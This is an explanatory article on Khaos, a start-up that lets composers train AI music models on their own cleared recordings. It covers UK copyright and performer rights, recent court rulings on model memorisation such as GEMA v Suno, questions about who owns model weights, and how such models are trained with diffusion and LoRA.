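# Khaos and composer-owned AI music models

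## What Khaos is and what it launched in December 2026

Khaos is a London start-up that helps composers turn their recordings into AI music models, which they train on their own computers and keep. Chris Green, a composer and former Director of Music and Audio at the games developer Crytek, launched it in the first week of December 2026. Boucher (2026) reported the launch on 2 December in *Former Crytek audio director launches Khaos*, published in the British games trade publication MCV/DEVELOP, and wrote that the training tool would open that week to roughly 200 composers on an early-access list. The article is the fullest public account of Khaos, but it quotes only Green, so its description of the product is in effect the company's own.

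The product has two parts. In the free Khaos Workshop, a musician trains a model locally, on their own machine. In the Listening Space, fans and clients pay to use that model within limits the composer sets. This is a composer-owned model, meaning that it learns from one composer's cleared music and that composer keeps it. By contrast, the companies behind services such as Suno and Udio keep the model and sell everyone access to it.

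### What a music model is

A generative music model is software that produces new audio in response to a request, which may be a written description, a set of lyrics or an existing recording to vary. Its core is a neural network, which *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) treats as a parameterized function fitted to training examples. The network takes in numbers that describe the request and produces numbers that describe sound. A very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines which output follows from which input. This can be written as y = f(x; w), where x is the request, w is the weights and y is the music. If the weights change, the same request produces different music.

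Training sets the model's weights. In one common design, software called a codec first compresses each recording into a long sequence of codes. The training software feeds the network the start of a sequence, and the network assigns a probability to every code that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the code that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection. To make new music, the finished model picks a code according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and picks another, and the codec turns the result back into sound. The other main design, latent diffusion, starts from noise and removes it step by step, but training it also means correcting the weights against examples.

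The end result is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and the software to run it can make music with it, so in practice a promise that a composer owns a model is largely a promise about who controls the file.

Modrzejewski and colleagues date usable text-to-music systems to early 2023. Jukebox could already produce whole songs with singing in 2020, but only at low fidelity and after hours of computing. Commercial services then moved from short instrumental clips to full songs, and record labels sued over the recordings used in training.

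This is the background to Green's complaint that AI music was "built on the work of people like me" without anyone asking. He says the lawsuits matter and are being won, but that a ruling "does not give a composer something to work with on Monday morning". Saying they are being won is a little generous, since Modrzejewski and colleagues describe continuing litigation, some settlements and licensing deals, and two judgments from the Munich Regional Court. They also warn that a deal between companies does not by itself show that musicians consented or were paid fairly.

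### From a folder of tracks to a paid request

Khaos allows only music that the composer owns and has cleared in writing with everyone who wrote or performed it. A composer with sixty finished tracks would first have to check the rights to each one. If thirty were commissions from games studios, the studios would probably own them, so she couldn't use them. If a cellist played on five of the rest, the cellist would have to agree before she could include those five.

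She loads the remaining tracks into the Workshop and starts the training on her own computer. If the tool works as Khaos describes, she does not have to upload her recordings to anyone else's servers at this stage. Boucher does not say how many tracks the Workshop needs, how powerful the computer must be or how long training takes.

Once the model works, she offers it in the Listening Space and sets limits on its use. Suppose a small studio has licensed one of her pieces for a puzzle game and now wants one version that runs 90 seconds longer and another without the piano. (Both requests come from Green's pitch.) The studio pays and the model generates the audio. Khaos logs each output, watermarks it with an inaudible signal that software can later recognise, and traces it to the tracks that shaped it. In the company's own tests, the tracing assigned 87p to 90p of every £1 to the correct track.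 Money then goes to the writers and performers on those tracks, including the cellist, and Khaos takes at most 10% of the revenue.

Green argues that generic AI music is squeezing composers in games, screen and production work, where deadlines are short and budgets small. He thinks a composer could keep some of that work by selling a cheaper tier of model-generated music in her own sound and finishing the tracks herself, rather than just collecting income from the model. According to Khaos, a track she completes remains a human-authored work, which she can register with a collecting society and sell with her normal warranties (the promises in a contract that the music is hers to sell). Boucher reports no such claim for audio that a client takes straight from the model.

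For a studio in another city to use a model stored on a composer's desktop, either the weights must go to a server or the composer's computer must answer the studio's requests. Boucher does not say which, and this is a fairly basic detail for a company whose selling point is that composers hold their own models.

Larger rights holders can also commission a Khaos site under their own brand for a fixed fee. These include labels, publishers and production music libraries, which license ready-made tracks to film, television and advertising.

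### How game composers earn their money

The composer in the example would normally have earned her living from games differently. Lance Phillips, a partner at the law firm Sheridans, told PRS for Music that a games company generally commissions music for a one-off fee and wants all the rights. The usual contract is work-for-hire, which Sound On Sound says gives the developer exclusive ownership of everything the composer produces in exchange for an agreed fee or rate. Some composers instead negotiate a licence fee, royalties on the soundtrack, a share of the game's earnings, or a full-time job.

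Film and television composers also start with a fee, but many make most of their money later. Each broadcast or stream of the programme legally counts as a public performance of the music, and the channel or service owes money for it. Schmidt (2019), in *Can Video Game Composers Get Royalties?*, notes that many productions pay quite small fees up front because the composer expects this second income.

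Composers give a collecting society the right to license performances of their work because they could not themselves bill every channel, bar and airline that plays it. The society sells licences to the users, collects the fees and passes the money to its members. In Britain the society for composers, lyricists and music publishers is PRS for Music. A separate body, PPL, handles sound recordings for record companies and performers, according to the UK government page *Licences to use music on television*. A single broadcast can therefore involve rights in both the composition and the recording. PRS for Music dates from 1914 and has 190,000 members, according to Women in Music's *PRS for Music and PRS Foundation*. It paid out £1.07 billion in 2025. In 2022 it paid out £836.2 million, according to its *Written evidence (LLM0071)* to a parliamentary committee.

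Very little of this money comes from people playing games. Playing a game at home, like watching a DVD there, is not a public performance of its music. The American society ASCAP argued that a download should count as a performance, as a stream does, but a US appeals court rejected the argument in 2010. Schmidt therefore advises game composers to assume the fee is all they will ever get.

There are exceptions. Many EU countries treat a download as partly a performance, and PRS for Music agreed a licence with Sony's European games business for music in games downloaded from the PlayStation Store between February 2007 and December 2013. PRS called the licence the first of its kind and planned to pay members in December 2014. Schmidt writes that the cheques can reach six figures for extremely successful games, but that no other games platform had a similar deal when he updated his article in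 December 2023. Game music can also earn royalties when it is played on television, in a concert or on Spotify, if the composer's contract lets her keep the writer's share.

Khaos is attractive by comparison because a client pays each time it uses the model, and nobody has to settle whether playing a game is a performance. But work-for-hire contracts also keep much of a game composer's best-known music out of the Workshop, since she does not own it.

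Khaos presents registration with a collecting society as part of its offer, but some of the studios it hopes to reach may prefer music without it. Schmidt tells of a European games company that hired and paid a freelance composer, then learned that the composer belonged to a society, refused to use the music, and switched to salaried composers. This is only one anecdote, and it is several years old.

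### Chris Green and the people around him

Green took a Tonmeister degree, which combines music with sound recording, and then studied at the Royal College of Music as a scholar. MAS Awards' *Chris Green*, his biography as a 2023 judge, lists his first jobs as in-house audio roles at Electronic Arts and Criterion Games, where he worked on the Harry Potter, Burnout and Need for Speed games, but gives no years for them. He then freelanced in advertising, on campaigns for clients including the Premier League, BBC Sport, Renault and Jaguar. From 2016 he worked on immersive events, including a *War of the Worlds* experience with the composer Jeff Wayne, and in 2021 he joined Crytek as Director of Music and Audio.

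It is unclear how much Green contributed to the soundtrack of *Hunt: Showdown*, Crytek's shooter set in 1890s Louisiana. Boucher lists it among his credits, "with Port Sulphur Band", a fictional group from the game. Crytek staff make the band's music. NME's *Meet Port Sulphur Band*, from late 2021, describes it as mostly the work of two people at that point: Nicolette Stewart, the lead narrative designer, and Dominik Zingler, an audio designer. The game's theme, "Rise Up Dead Man", came from Florian Füsslin, Crytek's former audio director, and Stewart added the words. NME does not mention Green. Cargo Records' *Shadows Calling* dates the band's first album to 2019, two years before he arrived.

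Green did not found the band, and its most famous song is not his, but the credit could still be accurate. The band released five singles in 2024, according to Crytek's *Developer Insight* (2024), and an album of 20 new tracks in December 2025, listed in Cargo Records' *Shadows Wake*. A director of music could well have written, produced or supervised some of that. Crytek calls the band "developer-led" and names no members, so how much he contributed is unclear. The band also illustrates the problem Khaos must handle, since one theme tune can involve a composer, a lyricist who sings and an employer.

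Green works with two academics at the Creative Computing Institute of University of the Arts London (UAL). One is Mick Grierson, a professor who co-founded the institute in 2018, according to Right Click Save's *Mick Grierson*. UAL's *Professor Mick Grierson* credits his laboratory with MAGNet, a 2016 audio-generating system that the band Massive Attack used to rework their album *Mezzanine*. It also lists Bronze Format Limited, a generative music company he co-founded in 2010.

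Phoenix Perry is a Reader in Games and Creative Technologies who builds machine learning tools for people without specialist training, according to University of the Arts London's page *Dr Phoenix Perry*. UAL Research Online lists her as one of ten co-authors on a 2025 conference paper about using small datasets for ethical and responsible AI music making, which is very close to what Khaos is attempting.

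Boucher says that Green "works with" the two of them but does not say whether either has a position or a stake in the company. Green has funded Khaos with his own capital, and the article mentions no outside investor.

### What is open and what is still to come

The Workshop is the only part of the announcement with an opening date. Khaos says it is free for any musician, but in December 2026 access goes to the 200 or so people on the early-access list, and others can join the queue. Boucher describes the Listening Space in the present tense but doesn't say when it opens or what a request costs. Boucher also doesn't name any composer who has trained a model or any client who has paid for one.

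Khaos and PRS for Music are still finalising formal terms, so their arrangement is at an earlier stage than the phrase "official partner" suggests. Khaos also has a letter of support from CISAC, the worldwide confederation of authors' societies, which had 230 members in more than 120 countries and territories when PRS for Music welcomed a joint education project with it. Such a letter is an endorsement and does not commit any of those societies to license or administer anything that a Khaos model produces.

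A composer's model could eventually run inside a game and generate music live as the player plays. This idea gives the launch most of its interest for games studios, but it is also the furthest off. Green says it "could be the future of game music" and has discussed it with game developers and with makers of audio middleware, the software that controls which sounds a game plays and when. Boucher doesn't name these companies, and Khaos calls live generation a direction, not a feature it is shipping. For now, Khaos offers studios evidence of consent and a record of where each output came from.

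## The rights a composer must clear, and what owning a model means

The consent that Khaos offers studios has to cover several rights, because the law treats a finished track as more than one piece of property. In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 divides a track into at least three.

The composition is the melody, harmony and structure of the music, as they could be written down. Lyrics have a separate copyright. Whoever wrote the composition normally owns it at first, and if two people wrote it together, neither can license it without the other. The recording is one particular version of that music captured in sound. Its copyright goes first to the producer, meaning whoever organised the recording. That is usually the composer if the track was made at home, but it may well be a games studio if the studio booked and paid for the session. Performers have rights too. A violinist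 who plays someone else's tune gets no share of the composition, but nobody may record her performance, or copy that recording, without her consent.

A model learns from all of this together, and its output can draw on one part without the others. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a generator that takes a short reference recording for each instrument and a mix of the surrounding parts. Swapping the reference recording changed the new part's tone but not its harmony, while swapping the mix changed its harmony but not its tone. They therefore credit the reference to the recording side and the mix to the composition side, but note that they base this on the model's behavior, not on copyright law.

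Infringement depends largely on whether one work resembles another, and a player's tone or style is mostly outside copyright. But a model's output can depend on training music that it doesn't resemble, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. In EU policy discussions, authors' societies have proposed that writers be paid when their works influence an output, but it is still undecided what would establish that influence. So if Khaos pays a violinist because her track shaped an output, she is probably relying on a contract, because her statutory rights may give her nothing when the output doesn't reproduce her playing.

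This makes the wording of the consent important. Boucher does not report the contents of Khaos's written request to writers and performers. The request would have to cover at least copying the track for training and selling what the trained model produces. Kim and colleagues used training data licensed for both. A violinist might not mind a private experiment on a friend's laptop but still object to a paid service that draws on her playing. She might also change her mind later, and the dependable way to remove a track's influence is to train the model again without it.

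### Who must agree to one game cue

Suppose a freelance composer wrote a two-minute battle cue for a strategy game four years ago. A friend co-wrote the melody, a session violinist played on it for a flat fee, and both writers signed a contract with the game studio. The composer now wants to load the cue into the Khaos Workshop.

That contract mostly determines whether she can. "Work-for-hire" is an American legal category. In Britain, a freelancer keeps the copyright in what she writes until she signs it away, but a buyout contract requires this, and afterwards it makes no difference that she wrote the cue.

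| The writers' deal with the studio | Who must agree before she trains on the cue |
|---|---|
| Buyout: both writers assigned all their rights to the studio | The studio and the violinist |
| Exclusive licence: the writers kept the copyright but promised the studio sole use | The studio, the co-writer and the violinist |
| Non-exclusive licence: the studio may use the cue in its game and the writers may use it elsewhere | The co-writer and the violinist |
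| Employment: both writers were on the studio's staff | The studio and the violinist |

The table's two licence rows apply to a composer who made the recording herself. If the studio booked the session, it may own the recording even if the writers kept the rights to the composition.

The violinist appears in every row because a release for "the game and its trailers" would not normally cover training a model. If she assigned all her rights to the studio, the studio could legally give permission in her place. Khaos's rule would still require the composer to ask her, since it applies to every performer.

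Khaos accepts only music that the composer owns and has cleared, which also creates a problem for a cue sold in a buyout. Even if the studio gave her written permission to train on the cue, she would have a licence but wouldn't own it. Read literally, the rule would require the studio to assign the rights back to her, and few studios have much reason to pay a lawyer to do that.

Asking every writer and performer can also miss other rights holders. If the composer has a music publisher, the publisher may own or control the composition. Game cues often use sampled instruments, whose licenses may forbid machine learning. An orchestral cue made entirely at a keyboard, with no performers to ask, could therefore be unusable for training.

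The record industry has already faced this problem with performers. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the US musicians' union, sued Warner Music and Universal Music over deals that license recordings to AI companies. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the union alleges that the deals fail to inform or compensate the musicians who played on the recordings. Khaos's rule would prevent this if composers follow it. Boucher does not say whether the company checks the signed forms or takes the composer's word.

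### What PRS for Music and CISAC can settle

The performing right that a composer assigns to PRS for Music covers playing her works in public and communicating them to the public, for example by broadcasting or streaming. The right to copy the music is separate and generally stays with her or her publisher. Training a model involves copying, so PRS membership does not by itself stop her from training one on her own compositions.

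Selling the output is less straightforward. If the Listening Space streams a passage that is recognisably one of her registered works, the stream probably uses the right she has assigned, which she can't license alone. In the Suno case, discussed below, the Munich court also treated offering the model itself as communication to the public, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). If a British court reasoned the same way about a model that had memorised PRS works, PRS could have a say over the model as well as its output.

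Formal terms between Khaos and PRS could deal with this, and could also set what Khaos pays for such uses and how a composer registers music she made with her model. Collecting societies can license AI companies when they want to. For example, GEMA, the German society, launched a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files in July 2026, according to Bristows.

But PRS can license only the rights it controls. It cannot consent for the violinist or license a cue that the studio owns. In the principles published in *AI and music copyright*, PRS commits to ensuring that creators are paid and credited. Khaos fits that principle well, but this does not give it a licence. CISAC wrote a letter of support, but it could not grant a licence, because the rights belong to its member societies or to the composers themselves.

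### Whether a model contains the music it learned from

After the composer trains her model, her collaborators' rights may extend to the file of weights. If the file contains copies of their music, duplicating it copies the music again and requires permission. If it holds only general patterns, permission for the training may be enough. Courts in London and Munich have disagreed on this question.

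In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it admitted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which alleged that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model.

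The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, it accepted that something intangible could in principle be an infringing copy but held that this model was not one. The judgment describes the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported the case going before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

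On 11 November 2025, a week after the High Court ruled, the Munich Regional Court I decided GEMA's case against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that they could reproduce them. Part of the evidence was that a model writing out a memorised lyric often gave each next piece of text a probability close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court counted the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. It also refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining, because keeping whole lyrics did not serve analysis. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

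The same Munich court extended this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno. The case covered six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It concerned only the compositions, not the sound recordings, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs and taken them from YouTube by stream-ripping, which saves a stream as a permanent file. GEMA typed simple prompts naming a song's title, lyrics and style, and received versions close to the originals.

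Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns and that GEMA had obtained the copies through complex prompting. The court rejected both arguments. GEMA had repeated some prompts more than 100 times, but they were short and open-ended, and the court thought that the memorised music, not the prompt, determined the output. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the sound. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026) reported that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works as parameters in its model, with a penalty of €250,000 per breach. The judgment is not final, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that Suno was considering an appeal.

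The Munich and London courts disagreed in their general statements about AI, and The Freelance says that the Munich court directly contradicted the London one, but the facts of the two cases also differed. The London judge found that Stable Diffusion had never stored a copy of Getty's pictures, while the model in the Munich case had reproduced the songs. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, the London ruling covers models that do not store copies of the work in question. A British court could therefore decide differently about a music model that reproduces its training tracks, and a model trained on a few dozen pieces by one composer is more likely than most to do that.

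The London ruling also protects Khaos's users less than it might seem to. The court didn't rule on Stability's training because Getty couldn't show that it took place in Britain. The Workshop runs on the composer's own computer, so if she lives in Manchester and includes the battle cue without the studio's permission, she makes an unauthorised copy in Britain, whatever the finished weights contain. The High Court made clear that it had not ruled on this kind of claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

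### Are the lawsuits being won?

Green's remark at the launch that the lawsuits "are being won" fairly describes GEMA's record of two wins out of two in the lower court, but results elsewhere are more mixed.

In the United States, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in August 2026. Bristows expected those cases to test whether fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying, covers training a music model. Warner had settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed a licensing deal, and Universal had made a deal with Udio. The settlements may well reflect the strength of the labels' claims, but they don't establish whether fair use covers training.

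In cases outside music, courts have reached different conclusions about AI and copyright. In Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, US courts treated AI training as fair use, largely because the companies' products did not reproduce the originals for users. According to JUVE Patent, the Munich court did its own analysis of US law and found that both cases differed from its own on that point. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Westlaw material. In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested in a non-binding opinion that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

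Rights holders are therefore winning some cases and losing others. They have won mostly where they could show that the model reproduces their work. The second half of Green's remark, that a ruling gives a composer nothing to work with on Monday morning, is more accurate than the first. The parties to the big cases are companies and collecting societies, and the union's lawsuit shows that musicians can feel left out even after their label has made a deal.

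Parliament has done little to help composers either. A report by an all-party parliamentary group describes how ministers abandoned earlier proposals and how talks on a voluntary code of conduct stalled in 2023. In May 2025 more than 400 artists and media figures, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush, wrote to the Prime Minister before a House of Lords vote on copyright and AI (*Creative titans and industry leaders urge the Prime Minister*, 2025). The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law the following month, left the rules on training unchanged and required ministers to report on the subject.

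A composer who trains only on cleared music does not need a new copyright exception, but one would still affect her. If Parliament allowed AI companies to train without permission, they could use the same tracks she had spent weeks clearing.

### What it means to own the weights

Boucher writes that composers can train a model and "own it outright". Under British law, however, a composer's ownership of a file of weights is less clear than her ownership of the laptop that stores it.

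English courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property, partly because copying a file leaves the original in place. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 makes it easier for courts to recognise new kinds of digital property, but it was written mainly for assets such as crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. A weights file fits that description poorly because anyone can duplicate it.

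Copyright in the weights is doubtful too. It normally protects a person's creative choices, and although the composer chose the tracks, the training software set the weights. The law of confidential information seems a better fit. It protects valuable secrets as long as their holder takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. It would therefore help her against an employee or contractor who took the file, but much less once the file was circulating online.

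The remaining protection is contractual. Khaos can promise never to claim the model, use it for its own purposes or let anyone else do so. That promise is worth having, because other companies' terms can be much less protective. Suno's terms, quoted in Green's *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, give the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to whatever users upload, including for training. A composer who keeps her recordings and her model on her own machine avoids granting such a licence.

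In the same article Green attacks Suno for telling paying subscribers that they own their songs. He argues that the promise is empty because the law recognises no copyright in AI-generated music and "you cannot transfer what you do not own". The same objection applies to Khaos if the law recognises no property in a set of weights, since telling a composer that she owns them does not create any. "Own it outright" is best read as a promise that the composer controls the file and the company has no claim on it.

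Someone might steal the model file and put it online. If the weights contain no copies of the composer's music, as the High Court found for Stable Diffusion, the copyright in her tracks does not help her against people who download it. If the model has memorised her tracks and a court follows the Munich ruling, every download copies her music and she can sue. But her co-writer's melody would then be in the file too, so he could object if she copied the model beyond what he had agreed to.

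This assumes she trained the whole model. If the Workshop starts from a base model that another company trained on other people's music, she would at best own the changes her tracks made to it, and would depend on that company's licence for the rest. Boucher's statement that each model trains "only" on cleared music seems to rule this out, but he doesn't describe the technical design. The London ruling would make an outside base model easier to use in Britain because, on Managing IP's reading, importing a model trained abroad is not secondary infringement if the model stores no copies.

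### Whom the no-resale rule binds

Khaos prohibits reselling a model, licensing it to an AI company or using it to train a new one, according to Boucher. He does not say who the rule applies to.

The rule may bind only Khaos. It appears in the same sentence as the foundation's veto over a sale of the company, which suggests it is a promise that neither Khaos nor a future buyer will profit from composers' models. That would be consistent with ownership, since the composer could still do what she liked with her model.

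If the ban on training another model also binds the composer, she does not own her model "outright". An owner can normally sell what she owns, but this composer could not accept an offer from an AI company, however good. Taken literally, the ban might even stop her from using last year's model as the starting point for a new one.

There is still a decent argument for restricting the composer's right to sell the model. The co-writer and the violinist agreed to let one person they knew train a model and sell its output within limits, not to let a large AI company have it. If the composer could sell the file to anyone, those limits would protect those two much less, and many performers would be sensible to refuse. Composers may be able to get written consents only if sale of the model is restricted. Khaos would do better to say this openly than to promise outright ownership.

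Clients could also use a model's output to train a competing model without access to the weights. Only a term in the client's contract would clearly prevent that. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, so none of these promises would apply to a stranger who found the file online. A composer considering the Workshop should ask to see the clause and check whom it binds.

### Registering and selling what the model produces

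Whether a finished track really counts as human-authored, as Khaos says it does, depends on what the composer does to finish it.

British copyright in a composition ordinarily requires the author's own creative choices. A composer who takes eight bars suggested by the model, rewrites the melody, changes the harmony and scores the result for strings has made many such choices, while one who only trims the ending and adjusts the volume has made very few. American law is similar. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* says that US copyright covers human authorship, and that it is hard to decide when a person's input to an AI system counts as authorship.

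Green's examples are a cue without the piano and a cue 90 seconds longer. The version without the piano is still her composition, since she wrote the notes that remain. The longer version mixes two minutes that she wrote with a 90-second extension, and her authorship of the extension is doubtful if she leaves it as the model produced it.

An unusual British rule might fill the gap. Under the 1988 Act, when a computer generates a musical work with no human author, the law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. So Green's statement that copyright law does not recognise AI-generated works is too broad for his own country.

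The rule is an uncertain basis for a business, though. Lawyers disagree about how a work with no human author can pass a test of originality that requires human creativity. It is also unclear who makes the arrangements for a Khaos output: the composer who trained the model, the client who typed the request, or the company that built the tool. The government consulted from December 2024 on abolishing the rule, so anyone who plans to rely on it would need to check that it is still in force.

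Sound recordings do not have to pass the same originality test as compositions in Britain, so the audio file may have its own copyright even where the composition in it has none. This would stop people from copying the file, but not from playing the same tune themselves.

Registering a track with a collecting society doesn't resolve any of this. Registration tells the society who wrote the music and in what shares, so that it can pay them, but does not create a copyright. In October 2025, ASCAP, BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN said that they would accept works that combine AI-generated material with human authorship, but not works generated entirely by AI. Khaos's claim about finished tracks is consistent with that policy. For British composers, the answer should come from PRS, whose terms with Khaos are not yet final.

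A mistake in the warranties would cost the composer money. A games studio that pays for a buyout expects her to promise that the music is original, that it infringes nobody's rights and that she can transfer all the rights in it. She cannot safely make the last promise for 90 seconds of music that may have no copyright to transfer. A careful contract would identify the AI-generated part and either lower the price or narrow the promise.

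Clearing the training tracks makes a composer's promise about infringement much safer, but even if everybody signed, the model can still reproduce music she has licensed exclusively to one client. Suppose she gave a studio exclusive use of a theme for racing games, and that studio let her train on it. Two years later a rival commissions a racing cue, and the model returns something very close to the theme. If she delivers it, she has sold the rival music that she promised only to the first studio, even though she wrote it and every performer agreed to the training.

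## Training a model on one composer's music

How a composer trains a model largely determines whether it reproduces a theme she has already sold. Boucher does not describe the Workshop's method, but musicians can already train models at home with other tools, and the Workshop probably follows similar steps. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of music and sound-effects models from Stability AI, the smaller of which run on home computers. *Fragmenta* (Azimi) presents an open-source app that lets musicians adapt those models to their own recordings without writing code.

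### Preparing and compressing the tracks

The composer with sixty finished tracks had to leave out thirty studio commissions. If the cellist agrees, the composer can use the other thirty, which would total two hours of music at an average of four minutes each.

She would start by cutting long silences and removing alternate mixes of the same piece, because a piece that appears five times in the folder counts five times in training. Then she needs a description for each track, such as "slow solo cello over a low drone, tense". The model learns to connect these words with sounds, so a client can later request something tense. Fragmenta can draft the descriptions by measuring the audio signal or by running a separate AI tagger, and it also accepts the musician's own vocabulary. Her own vocabulary is useful when all the music is by one composer, because an automatic tagger might well label all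 thirty of her tracks "cinematic orchestral", and the model would then learn nothing from the labels about how the tracks differ.

The next step is to compress the audio, because stereo sound at the usual rate of 44,100 samples a second takes 88,200 numbers a second, far too many for a home computer to model directly. Stable Audio 3 uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called an encoder, which compresses the audio, and a decoder, which rebuilds it. It does the same job as a codec but produces continuous values instead of codes from a fixed list.

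The encoder turns every 4,096 samples from each of the two channels, about a tenth of a second of audio, into 256 numbers. A four-minute track shrinks 32-fold, from about 21 million numbers to about 660,000. The sequence becomes 4,096 times shorter, but each step holds 256 values.

Stability AI trained the autoencoder to rebuild recordings accurately and to make its compressed numbers reflect musical properties such as which notes are sounding. It then kept the autoencoder's weights fixed while training the generator. A composer working at home would normally use the autoencoder without changing it.

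### Training the generator and making a cue

The generator learns by removing noise from music. The training software takes a compressed track x, mixes it with random noise n, and gives the network the mixture

z = (1 − t)x + tn,

where t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the mixture is noise. The network also receives t and the track's description. It has to predict n − x, the direction that leads from the music to the noise. The software corrects the weights to reduce the error and repeats the process with other tracks and other amounts of noise.

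To make new music, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the direction from music towards noise, and the software takes a small step the opposite way. After it repeats this enough times, the noise has become a compressed piece of music, which the decoder turns into sound. Evans and colleagues add two further stages of training so that the finished model needs fewer steps.

The same network can extend a recording. The software gives it the existing audio and a mask marking the part to fill in. To make a cue 90 seconds longer, one of Green's examples, the composer would keep her original two minutes and mask the 90 seconds after them. The medium version of Stable Audio 3 could do this in one pass because it can generate up to 6 minutes 20 seconds, while the small version is limited to two minutes.

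Green's other example, removing the piano from a cue, is harder for this kind of model. Evans and colleagues left out edits that add or remove an instrument on command because training a model to make them typically requires stems, which are separate recordings of each instrument. A composer who still has the project file can mute the piano there without using a model.

### Starting from nothing or from a base model

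If the composer trains a generator from scratch, its weights start as random numbers, and the model must learn rhythm, harmony, instruments and recorded sound from her two hours of music. Jukebox, the 2020 system that could produce whole songs, learned from more than a million songs.

Training from scratch works better for narrower jobs. RAVE is a small autoencoder that artists train on their own recordings and then play as an instrument. A musician can sing into a RAVE model trained on cello recordings and get back something like a cello. Training requires a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory, available throughout, according to the *Tutorial* from IRCAM, the Paris institute for music research. But RAVE mostly learns what sounds are like and does not write a two-minute cue from a written request.

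The alternative is to fine-tune a base model that has already learned the general patterns of music, so the composer's tracks are needed only to shift it towards her sound. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Home tools mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

A neural network stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

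W' = W + BA.

A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, matching the width of the network in the small version of Stable Audio 3, holds 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, B has 1,024 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 1,024 columns. Each holds 16,384 numbers, so the software trains 32,768 in total, about 3% of the original number. Multiplying B by A gives a full-size matrix built from only 16 independent patterns. The software can add this matrix to W to shift the base model's behaviour without rebuilding the model.

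*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) includes a scaling factor, α, in the formula W' = W + αBA. Raising α gives the composer's music more influence on the model, and setting it to zero restores the base model.

The small version of Stable Audio 3 has 20 layers. If the composer adapts four matrices of this size in each layer, she trains about 2.6 million numbers, compared with the generator's 459 million. At two bytes per number, her adapter (the trained addition) takes up about 5 MB, which is small enough to email, but it works only with the base model.

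### Whose music is in a Khaos model?

The main technical question about Khaos is whether the Workshop starts from a base model and, if so, whose music trained it. Boucher's statement that each model "is trained only on music the composer owns and has cleared" could describe the whole model or only the training done in the Workshop. If it describes only the Workshop training, any base model could have been trained on other people's music.

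| How the Workshop might build a model | Whose music shapes the result | Is the model trained "only" on the composer's music? |
|---|---|---|
| Every part from scratch | The composer's | Yes |
| A new generator with a ready-made autoencoder | The composer's, plus the recordings that taught the autoencoder to rebuild sound | Nearly |
| An adapter on a base model with licensed training data | The composer's and that of everyone in the base model's training data | Only the adapter is |
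| An adapter on a base model with unlicensed training data | The same, but without permission from the musicians in the base model | Only the adapter is |

Khaos seems most likely to be fine-tuning an existing model. It offers the Workshop to any musician, to run on their own machine, and proposes to sell the results to games studios. Thirty tracks are very little material for training a model from scratch to write and render convincing cues. If Khaos had managed that, it would be a notable technical result, and it would be strange for the launch not to mention it.

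There is some reason to doubt that Khaos uses a large base model. Green works with Mick Grierson and Phoenix Perry, whose research includes small, purpose-built music models, so Khaos has better access than most start-ups to people who know how to train without one. The word "only" is also unqualified, so a composer could fairly feel misled if the Workshop does use a base model.

A base model trained on licensed data would be far better than one trained on ripped streams, but it would still fall short of Khaos's own standard. Evans and colleagues trained Stable Audio 3 on licensed and Creative Commons data, and they say artists can therefore use it "without legal concerns". Creative Commons licences let creators permit copying by strangers in advance. A guitarist who released a track under one in 2010 gave general permission, and probably nobody asked him about AI. It would be odd for Khaos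 to require a signature from the composer's cellist while relying on the work of thousands of musicians who were never asked individually.

Those musicians would probably not be paid either. Khaos pays the people behind the composer's tracks, but if a client asks for a harp and the composer has never recorded one, the harp sound has to come from the base model.

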